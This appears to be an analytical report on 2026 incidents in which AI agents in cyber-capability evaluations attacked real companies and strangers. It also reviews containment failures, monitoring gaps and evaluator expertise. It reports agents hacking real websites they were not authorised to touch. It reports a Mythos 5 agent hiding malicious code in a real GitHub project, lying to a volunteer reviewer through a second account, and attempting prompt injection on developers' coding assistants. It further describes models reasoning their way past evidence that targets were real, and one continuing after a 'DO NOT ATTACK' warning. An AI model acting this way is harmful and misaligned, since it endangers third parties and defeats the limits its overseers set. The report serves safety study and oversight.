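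Anthropic's first reviews concentrated on tests that were supposed to be offline. It found more cases when it extended the reviews to tests and internal work in which models could use the internet. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic disclosed several minor incidents on 9 October, including one in which a model ran commands on a university's server. In another, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic judged the harm to be slight, but it suspended internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

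### Was it the set-up or the model?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which the model itself is disposed to act in ways its developers do not want. There was a reasonable case for this description. Anthropic had told the models something false about their environment and asked them to attack a company. The models used basic methods, pursued only the flag, and did not have to escape from anything.

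This defence doesn't cover Opus 4.7, which had worked out that its target was real and kept attacking it. The agent's apparent belief that it had permission is a better excuse, but not a very good one, because a human penetration tester looks up who owns an address before testing it. Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or permission in 1.5% of replays, but when researchers asked who exactly had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had authorised an attack on a real company's systems.

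Anthropic has since largely accepted the objection. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed the incidents to alignment problems as well as poor operational security. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, went further and named two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

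Researchers tried to read Mythos 5's beliefs more directly, using tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but the results were inconclusive. In 19% of the actions where the agent called its surroundings simulated, the tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic acknowledges that such tools can produce made-up content. The replays are stronger evidence because they measure what the model did when the facts in front of it changed.

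Training may explain part of the problem. Many of the websites in a model's training are simulated, so it may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on exercises that included impossible tasks, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version, mainly because its employees found it much more usable and the difference in safety test results looked small. Anthropic now considers removing those exercises a mistake. A later experiment supports this view, since a version trained on a wider range of these exercises showed less biased reasoning.

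The July description was therefore wrong, though understandable a week into an investigation. A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have made Opus 4.7 more likely to refuse to attack a company it had identified as real. That behavior matters whenever someone deliberately gives an agent internet access.

### One supplier, four developers

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had been involved too. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that a model had exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. The model also found and used login details for operating the site. As in Anthropic's tests, the models had been told they were offline. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

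A day later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's online service, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Meta did not name the model or the company. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* identifies the model as Muse Spark and cites a report by The Information that it made unauthorised changes to the other company's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

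In September, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Gemini guessed a password at one company, which shared its name with the fictional target. Web searches for the name led it to login details for the other two, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

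Google said Gemini stopped in all three cases once it realised the companies were real, and denied that this was misalignment (Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). Google had seen no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). But Gemini stopped only after it had got into the companies' systems, and Anthropic's replays show that one good outcome is weak evidence of what a model would usually do.

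One mistake could reach four developers because all four were customers of the same company, Irregular. Before the incidents, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* advertised that both OpenAI and Anthropic used its evaluation suite, and Irregular said that several leading developers were using its testing platform. A scenario that mistakenly used a real website's name would keep sending agents to that website, whichever developer had made them. Opus 4.7 found user accounts there with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. Several of the world's most capable models seem to have attacked this one obscure website.

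Sharing a supplier has advantages. A specialist can build more varied tests than a developer could alone, and results from the same test are easier to compare. Sharing also helped after the fault was found, because Anthropic's review led Irregular to check its other customers' tests. But four developers using the same test environment do not give one another an independent check on its containment. Each may also assume that somebody has examined the environment because the others use it.

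Irregular says that all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three July incidents used three different scenarios and only one involved a matching name. Irregular may be referring only to the matching name. If so, it has not said how many of its other scenarios had an open internet connection.

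### The checks that neither side made

The companies describe the cause differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its partner, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction to that effect. Irregular says the internet access in these tests was unintentional, but that realistic scenarios sometimes need controlled access. A customer could easily assume that its supplier's network was sealed when it was partly open.

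Under either account, someone could have caught the problem before the first run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. Anthropic wrote prompts that described the network as closed, apparently without testing whether it was. Irregular supplied the network and did not notice that it did not match the prompts. Anthropic says both companies could also have watched the logs during the runs and read the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards.

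In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and it set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially outside evaluations. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

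Irregular argues that such incidents are hard to spot because ordinary security tools flag nearly everything an agent does in a hacking test, and because the trouble usually began hundreds of turns into a run. Anthropic's cyber classifiers have the same limitation, since they would have reacted to the task instructions and ended the legitimate test too. The argument is fair for tests that allow some internet access. But if a test is supposed to be offline, any traffic to an outside address, apart from the connection to the model, means that something has gone wrong. A monitor can flag that traffic without judging whether an attack is part of the test.

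Irregular also sees nothing particularly notable in how any specific model behaved, because the real website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. That is a good reason not to read much into the models' skill, but it doesn't explain why some agents attacked the real site when their instructions included the simulated target's addresses and most runs stayed inside the test network.

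Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This seems the right attitude for both companies, since checking twice takes little extra work, and these incidents happened because each company could leave the checking to the other.

### What Irregular says it has changed

Irregular disabled the scenario with the matching name, reviewed its logs and says it has fixed the known problems. It is expanding its manual review of what agents do during tests and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree each test's set-up with the customer in writing and to recheck invented names before every run, since somebody may register a matching address after the first check. Anthropic has required its outside testers to commit to a set of practices before they resume work with less restricted models.

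Irregular has promised a white paper on safe testing but has given no publication date. A critic named Woodward told The Record that Irregular's account gave no dates or named owners for the repairs, and no criteria outsiders could use to verify them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. In early August, the company declined to say whether the fault had affected customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case was not yet public, although Irregular had told the affected developers in late July.

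METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement lets METR read transcripts and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with it. Anthropic mentions no similar access to Irregular, where the connection was left open. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers also received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems in October for safety reviews.

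## The UK AI Security Institute's test with internet access allowed

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic did not know that its agents could get online during Irregular's tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. One agent spent about 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and lied to people who obstructed it.

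### What AISI allowed

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new, harder one. Seven models made 122 runs across the two ranges. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, which separated it from AISI's other systems.

AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It describes both choices as common practice. But by its own account, it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents with the most reason to attack something had the fewest network restrictions.

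No agent escaped from its sandbox, and AISI says that none tried. In March, AISI had published a benchmark for measuring whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In July, though, the sandbox protected only AISI, because the agents could reach everyone else on the internet from the start without breaking out.

### An attack on two strangers

The most serious sequence of events began when an agent running Claude Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise. It found a software project whose name happened to match a keyword from the range's theme. The project led it to a second developer, whose email domain also happened to match an entry in the agent's network records.

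The agent decided on a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains that the agent planned to put malicious code into one developer's software and wait for an automatic update to carry it onto a machine in the range, though every step of this reasoning was wrong.

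The project was on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. The agent opened an account there and proposed a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. If the project's maintainer had accepted the change, the malicious code could have compromised anyone who worked on the project or later downloaded it.

A student at the University of Texas at Dallas, Sinan Can Demir, warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, altered the code to hide the evidence, and used a second account to pose as a user who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in his own sandbox, assessed it with Claude's help, and confirmed that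 it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

The agent also sent deceptive emails and files to both developers. It tried to get their coding assistants to run its code through prompt injection, which means planting hidden instructions that an AI system may read and obey.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect. In one case, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) describes, the agent briefly had access to Demir's sandbox while he was testing the code. If he had run the code on his ordinary computer, the agent might have had access to that instead. The finding of no harm leaves out the time strangers spent fending off an agent that was lying to them.

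AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code, but the public warning came from Demir, a volunteer who had no responsibility for the project. The last protection for the project's users was that Demir happened to look at the code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

### How often agents went out of scope

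AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models and says that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-scope actions came from a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 actions, so the other nine of the ten affected runs must have been Mythos 5 runs.

| | Runs | Out-of-scope actions | Affected runs | Share of runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% |
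| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Comparing 17 actions with 2 exaggerates the difference between the models, because one Mythos 5 agent took most of the 17. Comparing runs, 9 in 43 against 1 in 35, is fairer. If every run were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

But the runs were not independent. Although virtual machines kept the agents apart inside AISI, one Mythos 5 agent left its login details and instructions in public on GitHub, where later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. The Hacker News adds that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. For example, one of them may have had more runs on the harder range.

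The affected runs also varied in seriousness, and not all of the 21% of Mythos 5 runs that were affected involved attacks on people. In four of the Mythos 5 runs and in the Sol run, agents made their own attack tools reachable from the public internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Sol opened accounts with six outside services and got past four checks meant to keep out bots. It tried to attack the range's own target from outside, but failed because of how it had set up its server. Sol misused other companies' services, but this was much less serious than trying to deceive a stranger into spreading malware.

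These rates can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents a difficult hacking task, told them not to give up, removed the classifiers and let them go anywhere online. Few users of a released model would combine all of these conditions, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

The rate also varies between tests. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each challenge began with an account of earlier failed attempts, which may have raised these figures.

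### The causes AISI names

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, but deception was one of the methods it found after others had failed. Schneier calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

In some runs, AISI mistakenly gave agents on the new range the prompt written for the old one, which made a hard task look harder. The agents wrongly concluded that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. Impossible tasks had contributed to OpenAI's July incident, so the wrong prompt may have contributed to the agents' behavior here too.

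However, Digital Health Insights reports that AISI cannot confirm that the wrong prompt increased the behaviour, because the difficulty of the task may have been enough to cause it. Some agents that had the necessary instructions also went out of scope, so correcting the prompt would not have prevented every case, though it might have prevented some. AISI could test the prompt's effect by giving the same model both prompts on a copy of the range with a simulated internet. The 100 simulated challenges can't show this effect, because all of them began with failure.

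AISI also gave the agents no explicit rules about what they could do online, such as a ban on using the internet for an attack or manipulating real people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such rules. The working notes from the most serious run list three networks as targets and a few internal systems as off limits. A human penetration tester would understand that anyone not on a list of targets is also off limits.

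An explicit prohibition would probably have helped, since a direct instruction to stay out stopped Opus 4.7 in all of Anthropic's replays. It may not be enough for Mythos 5. During long runs, software replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to one of these summaries, and Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 simulated runs. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A model might give the warning more weight if it were in the main prompt.

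AISI also blames its delay in revisiting the decision to allow open internet access. It had unusually good evidence that the decision was becoming outdated. Its measurements showed that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and on 21 July it reported finding cheating in all its capability evaluations.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face (Clyde & Co, *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, 2026). AISI's runs began four days later. In AISI's defence, OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier, and Anthropic had not yet disclosed that its models attacked outsiders when they simply had internet access. But Anthropic had stopped all its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, so there was enough time to react.

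Willison finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing classifiers, and is more surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. Willison is right that nothing in the design would have stopped an agent from attacking a stranger. Still, AISI found no out-of-scope action in 112 of the 122 runs, so the design allowed an attack but did not make one likely in any single run.

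A narrower connection could have served AISI's purpose. The agents needed the internet to download tools, which mostly means reading from it, whereas opening accounts, proposing code and sending emails involve writing to it. A gateway that let agents fetch files from approved sites and blocked everything else, much as the GQ laboratory did with malware, would probably have protected both developers, though it would have made the test somewhat less realistic.

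### Three days to the alarm and an hour to containment

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also suspended access to four models across the organisation, including two that were not involved in the out-of-scope actions.

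AISI responded well once the alarm sounded. OpenAI had taken much longer to begin stopping its runs earlier that month. But AISI's agents had started going out of scope on 25 July, and by the time of the alarm one of them had already argued with Demir in public and sent both developers emails that AISI could not take back.

Luck also played a part. The agent's use of the anonymity network triggered the alarm, so an agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have carried on for longer. Demir's warning was publicly visible on the GitHub page while the agent was still working, but Demir did not know that the account belonged to an AI agent and so could not have alerted its operator. Monitoring built for the evaluation could have checked whether each connection served the purpose of the test. For example, an agent with permission to download tools has no reason to open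 an account under a false name.

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alarm. It had already told GitHub about the incident, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts by the time iTnews covered the incident. It now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access.

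### Did the agent think its targets were real?

At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real". It also referred to the developers as "personas" and seems to have concluded that they were part of the exercise. These ideas are compatible because an evaluator could put invented people on a real website. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed and said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

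Järviniemi and colleagues tried to resolve this by changing what the agent knew. They took the summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code. The summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", so the agent had carried its guess into later work as an established fact. They replaced these words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developers were not authorised targets. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly what it was doing.

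After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some of these runs may not have ended in an attempt. A separate analysis by Anthropic also suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behavior than other models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

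Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", similar to the biased reasoning Anthropic had found in its own incidents. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. Another was the circular argument that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because no proper exercise would allow an attack on an outsider.

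All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on. An AI judge found that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of 25 runs and supported the model's view in only one.

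This explanation is uncertain for two reasons. The reviewers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have looked harder for faults in arguments for the wrong answer. Mythos 5 may also have given the question little thought until somebody asked. In the 100 simulated challenges, its reasoning mentioned real-world harm in only 40% of the runs in which it attacked. In the other 60%, carelessness fits the evidence at least as well as self-deception.

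The follow-up study is also harder to interpret because everything in it was simulated, so a model that suspected a simulation was right. This probably had little effect on the main result, because in just 9% of the continued runs Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated. GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility so often that the researchers left that model out of this part of the comparison.

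Mythos 5 was not the only model with a gap between its answers and its actions. Six of the seven models in the comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

Newer Anthropic models tried to deliver malicious code much less often in the 100 challenges: Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But these models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. They may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-5.5 also made no attempts, but when it held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might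 have gone ahead.

The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's view that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Anthropic's classifiers might well have done so. A monitor that relies on the agent's own reasoning is less dependable, since claims about a simulation had already misled one such monitor at Anthropic. Such claims also occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models showed awareness of being in a simulation during the company's internal use.

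Sixteen clarifications about its target did not stop Mythos 5, whatever it believed. Evaluators therefore can't rely on describing the environment more accurately to restrain a model like this one.

In August, AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, but it had not settled the review's scope. The follow-up study says AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, and by mid-November AISI had announced no findings from the review. METR's agreement with Anthropic does not cover this incident. An outside review would be useful because the study focuses on the model's failings and does not examine AISI's decisions. The study also used Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to run the simulations and classify the results. METR could check those classifications, but it can explain why AISI left the internet open only if the review's scope includes that decision.

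## Do evaluators have the security expertise they need?

When AISI's agents attacked two strangers in July, AISI already restricted network access in all its other evaluations, so it knew about the precaution that was missing from this one. Security professionals have still asked whether the people who run these tests are qualified.

Evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities need four skills. They have to design attacks that resemble real ones, judge what a score implies about danger outside the test, run infrastructure that can contain a capable attacker, and respond when something goes wrong.

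### Four jobs that need different skills

A team can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. Irregular credits its combined expertise in AI, cybersecurity and evaluation theory for the multi-step attack scenarios it designs, which several leading developers use. But it left a test network connected to the internet. AISI designed a test that let agents attack anyone online, but it ended every run within about an hour of the alarm. Anthropic failed to check whether the network was closed, but later worked out in detail why its models had attacked real companies.

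Designing attacks can also conflict with containing them. Frenkel reports in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that Irregular sometimes gives a model an impossible task and scores the techniques it tries. This is a sensible way to see the range of a model's methods, but anyone responsible for containment would expect an impossible task to make the agent more likely to look for a solution outside the test environment. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution.

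### Who does the work

Public information about staffing is patchy. The figures below come from AISI, Gates and Szakal's budget presentation *NIST Budget Update* (2026), and Frenkel's article.

| | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
| CAISI (United States) | No headcount in the budget presentation | $11 million, with $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
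| Irregular | About 45 employees | About $80 million raised from investors |

AISI's budget is roughly eight times CAISI's, though both institutes work on much more than hacking. AISI, for example, also studies how AI influences people and how to control misaligned models. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Other leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI does not say how many of its 100 or more technical staff build hacking tests, or how many keep them contained.

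UK AISI's job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, open until 30 August 2026, is for a manager on the team that does this work. Applicants need experience of running technical programmes and fluency in advanced AI, and the successful candidate must pass government security vetting. The listed requirements do not include experience of securing networks or handling incidents. Because this is a management post, the advertisement is only limited evidence of the engineers' expertise. It does show that they are under pressure to work quickly, since UK AISI wants the manager to help a small team "move at the speed of billion-dollar AI companies".

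CAISI has less money and a less certain future. The think tank IFP argues that CAISI's operating budget, which it puts at $15 million, is too little for its tasks, though IFP may not be counting the same items as the budget presentation. According to CyberScoop, CAISI's parent body, NIST, has lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office. That figure covers the whole agency, so it does not show whether CAISI shrank. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests that establishing CAISI in law would give it stability and might help it attract talent.

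Irregular's two founders came from AI research at IBM and from Google's research department, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Their backgrounds don't show what the other 40 or so employees know about securing a network. Wijk and colleagues report that METR sent two of its own staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI, but the size of one visiting team does not indicate METR's overall resources.

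Even less information is available about the developers' own teams. Anthropic has said how many engineers it moved to security work, but not how many people build or secure its hacking tests. OpenAI's technical report lists the kinds of specialist that an incident may require, but not how many the company has. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either company has enough qualified people.

### Skill, ownership or pace

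The best evidence that OpenAI lacked expertise is that on 27 June its on-call staff advised letting a suspicious run continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to missed warning signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and model training. Someone trained to investigate network intrusions may know what a scan means but not why a message board between agents is dangerous.

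This is partly a problem of skill, but OpenAI's remedy also covers who has the authority to make decisions. The company plans to define which signs of misalignment require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test or approve restarting it. It also promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Better-trained responders would have helped in June, and so would a rule to stop the run after an unexplained attack on the company's own network.

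The unverified network settings are weaker evidence of a lack of skill. Anthropic and Irregular both had people who could have tested the connection in a few minutes, and it didn't take a specialist to spot that Irregular's network had an open connection. If skill were the main problem, we would expect mistakes that only a specialist could spot, such as the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

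Live monitoring falls somewhere in between. Irregular blames the limits of existing tools. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec, who thinks Irregular should have solved this problem before it sold testing services. Elze is right about tests that were meant to be offline. Monitoring is harder when agents have permission to use the internet, and few people can have much experience doing it.

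A shortage of security experts doesn't seem to explain the incidents. The contractor that left the connection open was a specialist security firm, and AISI's security team caught AISI's agents using general monitoring that wasn't built for that purpose. AISI had people with the right skills but hadn't assigned them to watch the evaluation while it ran.

Rapid growth made all of this worse. Anthropic ran its first hacking evaluations in February 2025, on a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Less than a year and a half later, it had more than 141,000 runs to review. It was also expanding its training exercises, which are separate from capability evaluations, and by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them. When it froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the exercises in use. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings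 as false alarms.

Unclear ownership seems to explain more of the 2026 incidents than a lack of skill does, and the fast pace helps explain why nobody revisited old decisions. Skill may matter more in the future. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may stop being true as models improve. An evaluator whose agents can find unknown flaws in the sandbox needs people who are very good at building sandboxes.

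### Normal practice and sloppy practice

Many outside experts gave their opinions in July and August, often before the companies had published the details. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says OpenAI was "maybe a little sloppy" with its evaluations. The technical report later supported this criticism, though more strongly for OpenAI's response than for its sandbox. Agents needed previously unknown flaws to escape in July, but staff had already failed to act on clear warnings in May and June.

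Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta before co-founding the start-up Abundant Security, takes a milder view. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, he says that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that the models' ability had changed. This is a good defence against the charge that OpenAI was unusually reckless, but it does little to defend the usual practice, which had worked for years largely because the models were weak. Saxe also thinks that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap the test, which means leaving it with no connection to any other network, though he acknowledges that he did not know the details of the set-up.

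Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos also recommends a complete air gap. This is more practical for a developer than for an outside evaluator. The developer can run its model inside the closed network, while the evaluator normally has to connect to the developer's servers to use it.

After the attack, OpenAI said it had added monitoring that looks at an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. This surprised Stephen Casper of Harvard, who told Scientific American that such monitoring should be standard. A download that looks harmless on its own may be suspicious if it follows a day of failed break-ins.

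Schneier is harder on the companies than on AISI. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, he says that OpenAI "screwed up really badly" and that the companies must get better at security ("God yes"). He calls AISI "a good group" and likes the lessons it drew. AISI deserves credit for its openness, since it published some of its prompts and counted the out-of-scope actions. But OpenAI did better on network design, because its agents had to defeat a barrier and AISI's agents did not. Schneier does not want evaluators to stop testing, since attackers will use the models anyway.

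Other security executives stress that the mistakes were ordinary. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum of Above Security calls them preventable, and Robert Costello of Merlin Group expects leading AI companies to design systems "that assume human error". Anthropic's later checks support this advice, because they suggest that such mistakes are common even at a company that is looking for them. Anthropic found various faults in the sandboxes of its internal evaluations, and models had used them, but none led to the compromise of an outside system.

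Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, which helps companies look for software flaws, doubts that anyone yet has the necessary expertise. She told Frenkel that AI researchers resemble Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands. The comparison is a little too generous to the evaluators, because Curie had no established rules to follow, whereas they could have learned from malware laboratories, which had been blocking traffic by default for more than a decade.

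More specific warnings also came before July. For example, Barnett and Thiergart warned about stolen models in 2024, and AISI was measuring sandbox escapes by March 2026. Long before these warnings, alignment researchers had discussed the general worry that a capable AI might escape containment. Evaluators could not tell from any of this which of their own networks was open.

### What a hacking score can show

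An evaluator can contain an agent perfectly and still misread the result. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many researchers treat success on a hacking benchmark as direct evidence of danger. A full risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. Choosing an ability to test identifies the hazard, but the score gives only part of what is needed to estimate how often it will occur, because an attacker who could use a model may have no reason to.

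Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as their main example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models can write convincing fraudulent emails cheaply. Writing the emails may never have been the hard part, in which case a benchmark of email writing measures the wrong thing. They acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the tools.

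They also gave models 100 realistic questions that an attacker might ask an assistant. The models usually complied, with moderate accuracy, and the researchers judged this use a moderate risk. That judgement is now a poor guide to AI hacking in general, because none of the questions covered getting into a network or moving between machines inside it, and agents did both at Hugging Face. The argument about benchmarks has held up better. In 2026, it also applied in the other direction, because a score against hard targets is little evidence of how many easy ones exist. Models that failed to reach their assigned targets got into real companies through weak passwords and other basic faults.

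Saturation also makes models hard to compare. Suppose a model solves 38 of 40 tasks, a score of 95%. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 84% to 99%. The test can barely distinguish this model from a slightly better or worse one, and it can't measure how much harder a task either could solve. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Amin Karbasi of Cisco says uniformly high scores may mean companies are training on the benchmark. An evaluator who mistakes a high score for the limit of a model's ability may choose too weak a sandbox for the next test.

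Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive and create new dangers. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark built from serious, unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark of just 20 flaws would cost $1–2 million, or 9–18% of CAISI's $11 million budget. EquiStamp would then have to guard a collection of flaws that many criminals would want to steal.

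According to Canal, one leading developer dismissed the problem and said its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. Depending on where the model looked, it could search strangers' live systems without permission. Whoever made the suggestion may have understood how to get a difficult test with little effort, but had not thought enough about containing it.

Irregular responded to saturation by testing whole attack operations instead of single tasks, and at first no model it tested could complete any of them. Such tests do not stay too hard for models for long, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

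Evaluators also need skill in measurement. NAAIMES (2026) is a guide from the international network of government AI institutes that helps outside evaluators choose a test, design the procedure and get the best performance from a model. Evaluators who follow it should produce more reliable scores, but that doesn't mean they can keep the agent inside the test.

### Testing on the developer's terms

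Outside evaluators also depend on AI companies for access to the models they test. Some told Axios that they used to get weeks with a model before its release and now get days. They often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can send, so they reach the limit before they can run a large test.

This makes it hard to find failures as rare as those in Anthropic's review. A hurried evaluator may also skip checks on the test environment because the checks would take time away from testing the model.

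Developers give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have reasons to avoid annoying them. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. Chan thinks this dependence is why testing periods are short and connections are limited.

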